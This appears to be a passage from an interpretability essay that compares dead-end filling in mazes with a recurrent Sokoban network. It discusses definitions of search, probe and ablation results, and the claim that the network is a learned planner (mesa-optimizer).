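The AI Safety Camp team that described "back-filling" in 2023 made a different distinction, between search and heuristics. It used "heuristic" to mean a shortcut that a model learns in training, such as a memorized solution to a pattern that recurs across mazes, and "search" to mean explicitly considering possible future steps while deciding on the next one. The team wrote that some of its hypotheses fall between the two.

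Dead-end filling doesn't fit either description well. It memorizes nothing, and it provably solves perfect mazes of any size. It also never chooses a next step, because it works on the whole maze at once. On a looser reading, it does take future steps into account, because it closes a wrong exit from a junction only after it has closed everything beyond that exit.

The team expected a model that searches to cope better with unfamiliar mazes than one that relies on heuristics. DT-Net's results on this test are mixed, since it handles much larger mazes but fails on mazes with loops. Robustness is a poor way to distinguish search from heuristics here, because even an exact algorithm can fail as badly as a heuristic when a maze violates its assumptions.

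| Reading | Verdict on dead-end filling |
|---|---|
| A heuristic is a memorized pattern | Not a heuristic |
| A heuristic is any shortcut that relies on a feature of the training mazes | A heuristic, because it relies on the absence of loops |
| Search considers future steps before choosing the next one | Not search |
| Search lets what lies ahead determine each fork | Search |
| Search generates, evaluates and selects plans | Not search |

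The last reading comes from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. Search then means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. This is the most useful of the five readings because researchers can look for each part separately. Dead-end filling doesn't generate, evaluate or select among plans. On a perfect maze its finished output can serve as a plan, but a half-filled maze only shows which cells the rule hasn't eliminated yet.

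Researchers in this field often disagree about what counts as "search". The essay *Searching for Search*, which inspired the maze team, says that "we don't even know what 'search' is". A later one, *searching for searching for search*, argues that the project of finding search inside networks may be too confused to be worth pursuing. Dead-end filling gives some support to that worry, because people can reasonably disagree about whether to call it search even though every step of the algorithm is known.

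### From mazes to Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Erasing dead ends wouldn't solve a level, because the order of the pushes matters and each push changes the board. The network that Garriga-Alonso and his colleagues chose has about 1.3 million weights, not many more than DT-Net. It has three recurrent convolutional layers, which run three times before every move. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels and a small penalty for every step.

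The network attracted attention because it plays better when given more time to compute. When researchers showed it the opening position for six extra steps before its first move, its success rate rose by 4.7%. Garriga-Alonso took this as a sign of planning. On its own, this is weak evidence for search, because DT-Net also solves harder mazes with more iterations, and dead-end filling explains that without planning.

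Evidence from inside the network is stronger. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as planning, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them guide its actions. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's state. A probe with 160 parameters could use the state at a single square to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The same kind of probe did much worse when it read the original board instead.

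The plans grew from the boxes and the targets at the same time. Changing the state to represent a different plan also changed what the network did. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is less systematic. In one example, it extended an obvious route, dropped it because it was infeasible, and formed a longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network of the same design and agreed that it has a plan that affects its moves, but they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. They had found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values. The network's benefit from extra time also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

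### What the weights showed

In *Interpreting learned search*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) sorted the network's 96 channels by hand and found 59 "path channels", which store future moves. They then used the weights between these channels to work out how the network builds a plan.

1. The encoder, which processes the image of the board, starts short pieces of plan at the player, the boxes and the targets.
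2. Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, lengthen each piece one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a piece usually turns only when it can't continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which stop the extension. The same kernels can carry those values back along a blocked piece and erase it, so that another direction takes over.
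4. If a box could go in two directions from a square, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

The kernels in the second step act as a transition model, meaning they encode how each move changes the position. No one gave the network this model, so it must have learned it from play.

To test whether the plan is in the path channels, the researchers erased what those channels had carried over from earlier steps. The network then solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number of solved levels by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. When the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They also found path channels and extension kernels in four other separately trained networks, so the findings are unlikely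 to be due to luck in one training run. The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no label.

Based on this evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found a mesa-optimizer, and in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call the network a "concrete example" of one. Their later analysis adds evidence that the 2024 study lacked, showing that two complete routes can be active at the same time before one suppresses the other.

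The case for calling this search is weak on the objective, because the network has no separate score for each plan. Instead, the strength of the activations that store a plan also determines whether the plan survives. In one test, researchers started the network with two half-built routes for the same box, one 13 steps long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, although training had penalized every step. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, it chose the shorter route. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first, and whether this preference counts as an explicitly represented objective is debatable.

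### What dead-end filling lacks

The comparison with Sokoban makes the limits of the maze algorithm more concrete.

| Feature | Sokoban network | Dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores at a square | Directions of future moves, with strengths | Whether the cell is still open |
| Where it begins | The player, the boxes and the targets | The dead ends |
| Transition model | Kernels that move a plan to the next square | None; it only counts open neighbours |
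| Blocked routes | Erases plans that it had built | Erases corridors that were there from the start |
| Two routes to the same goal | The stronger suppresses the weaker | Keeps both |

The neighbour count contains some information about movement, because it depends on which cells are adjacent. But the rule never uses this information to compute where a walker would be after a step.

The Sokoban network most resembles dead-end filling when it erases blocked routes. In both cases, a signal starts at an obstruction and travels back along a corridor, closing it square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues can call this backtracking in the Sokoban network because the network had tentatively chosen the route it erases. Dead-end filling closes corridors without first choosing a route, so it does not backtrack in this sense.

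When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which two directions suppress each other (last row of the table), the Sokoban network kept both routes to the target, as dead-end filling does in a maze with two routes. Versions of DT-Net trained on mazes with loops often draw only one route. Looking for channels that suppress each other in those versions would help show whether they have learned to compare routes.
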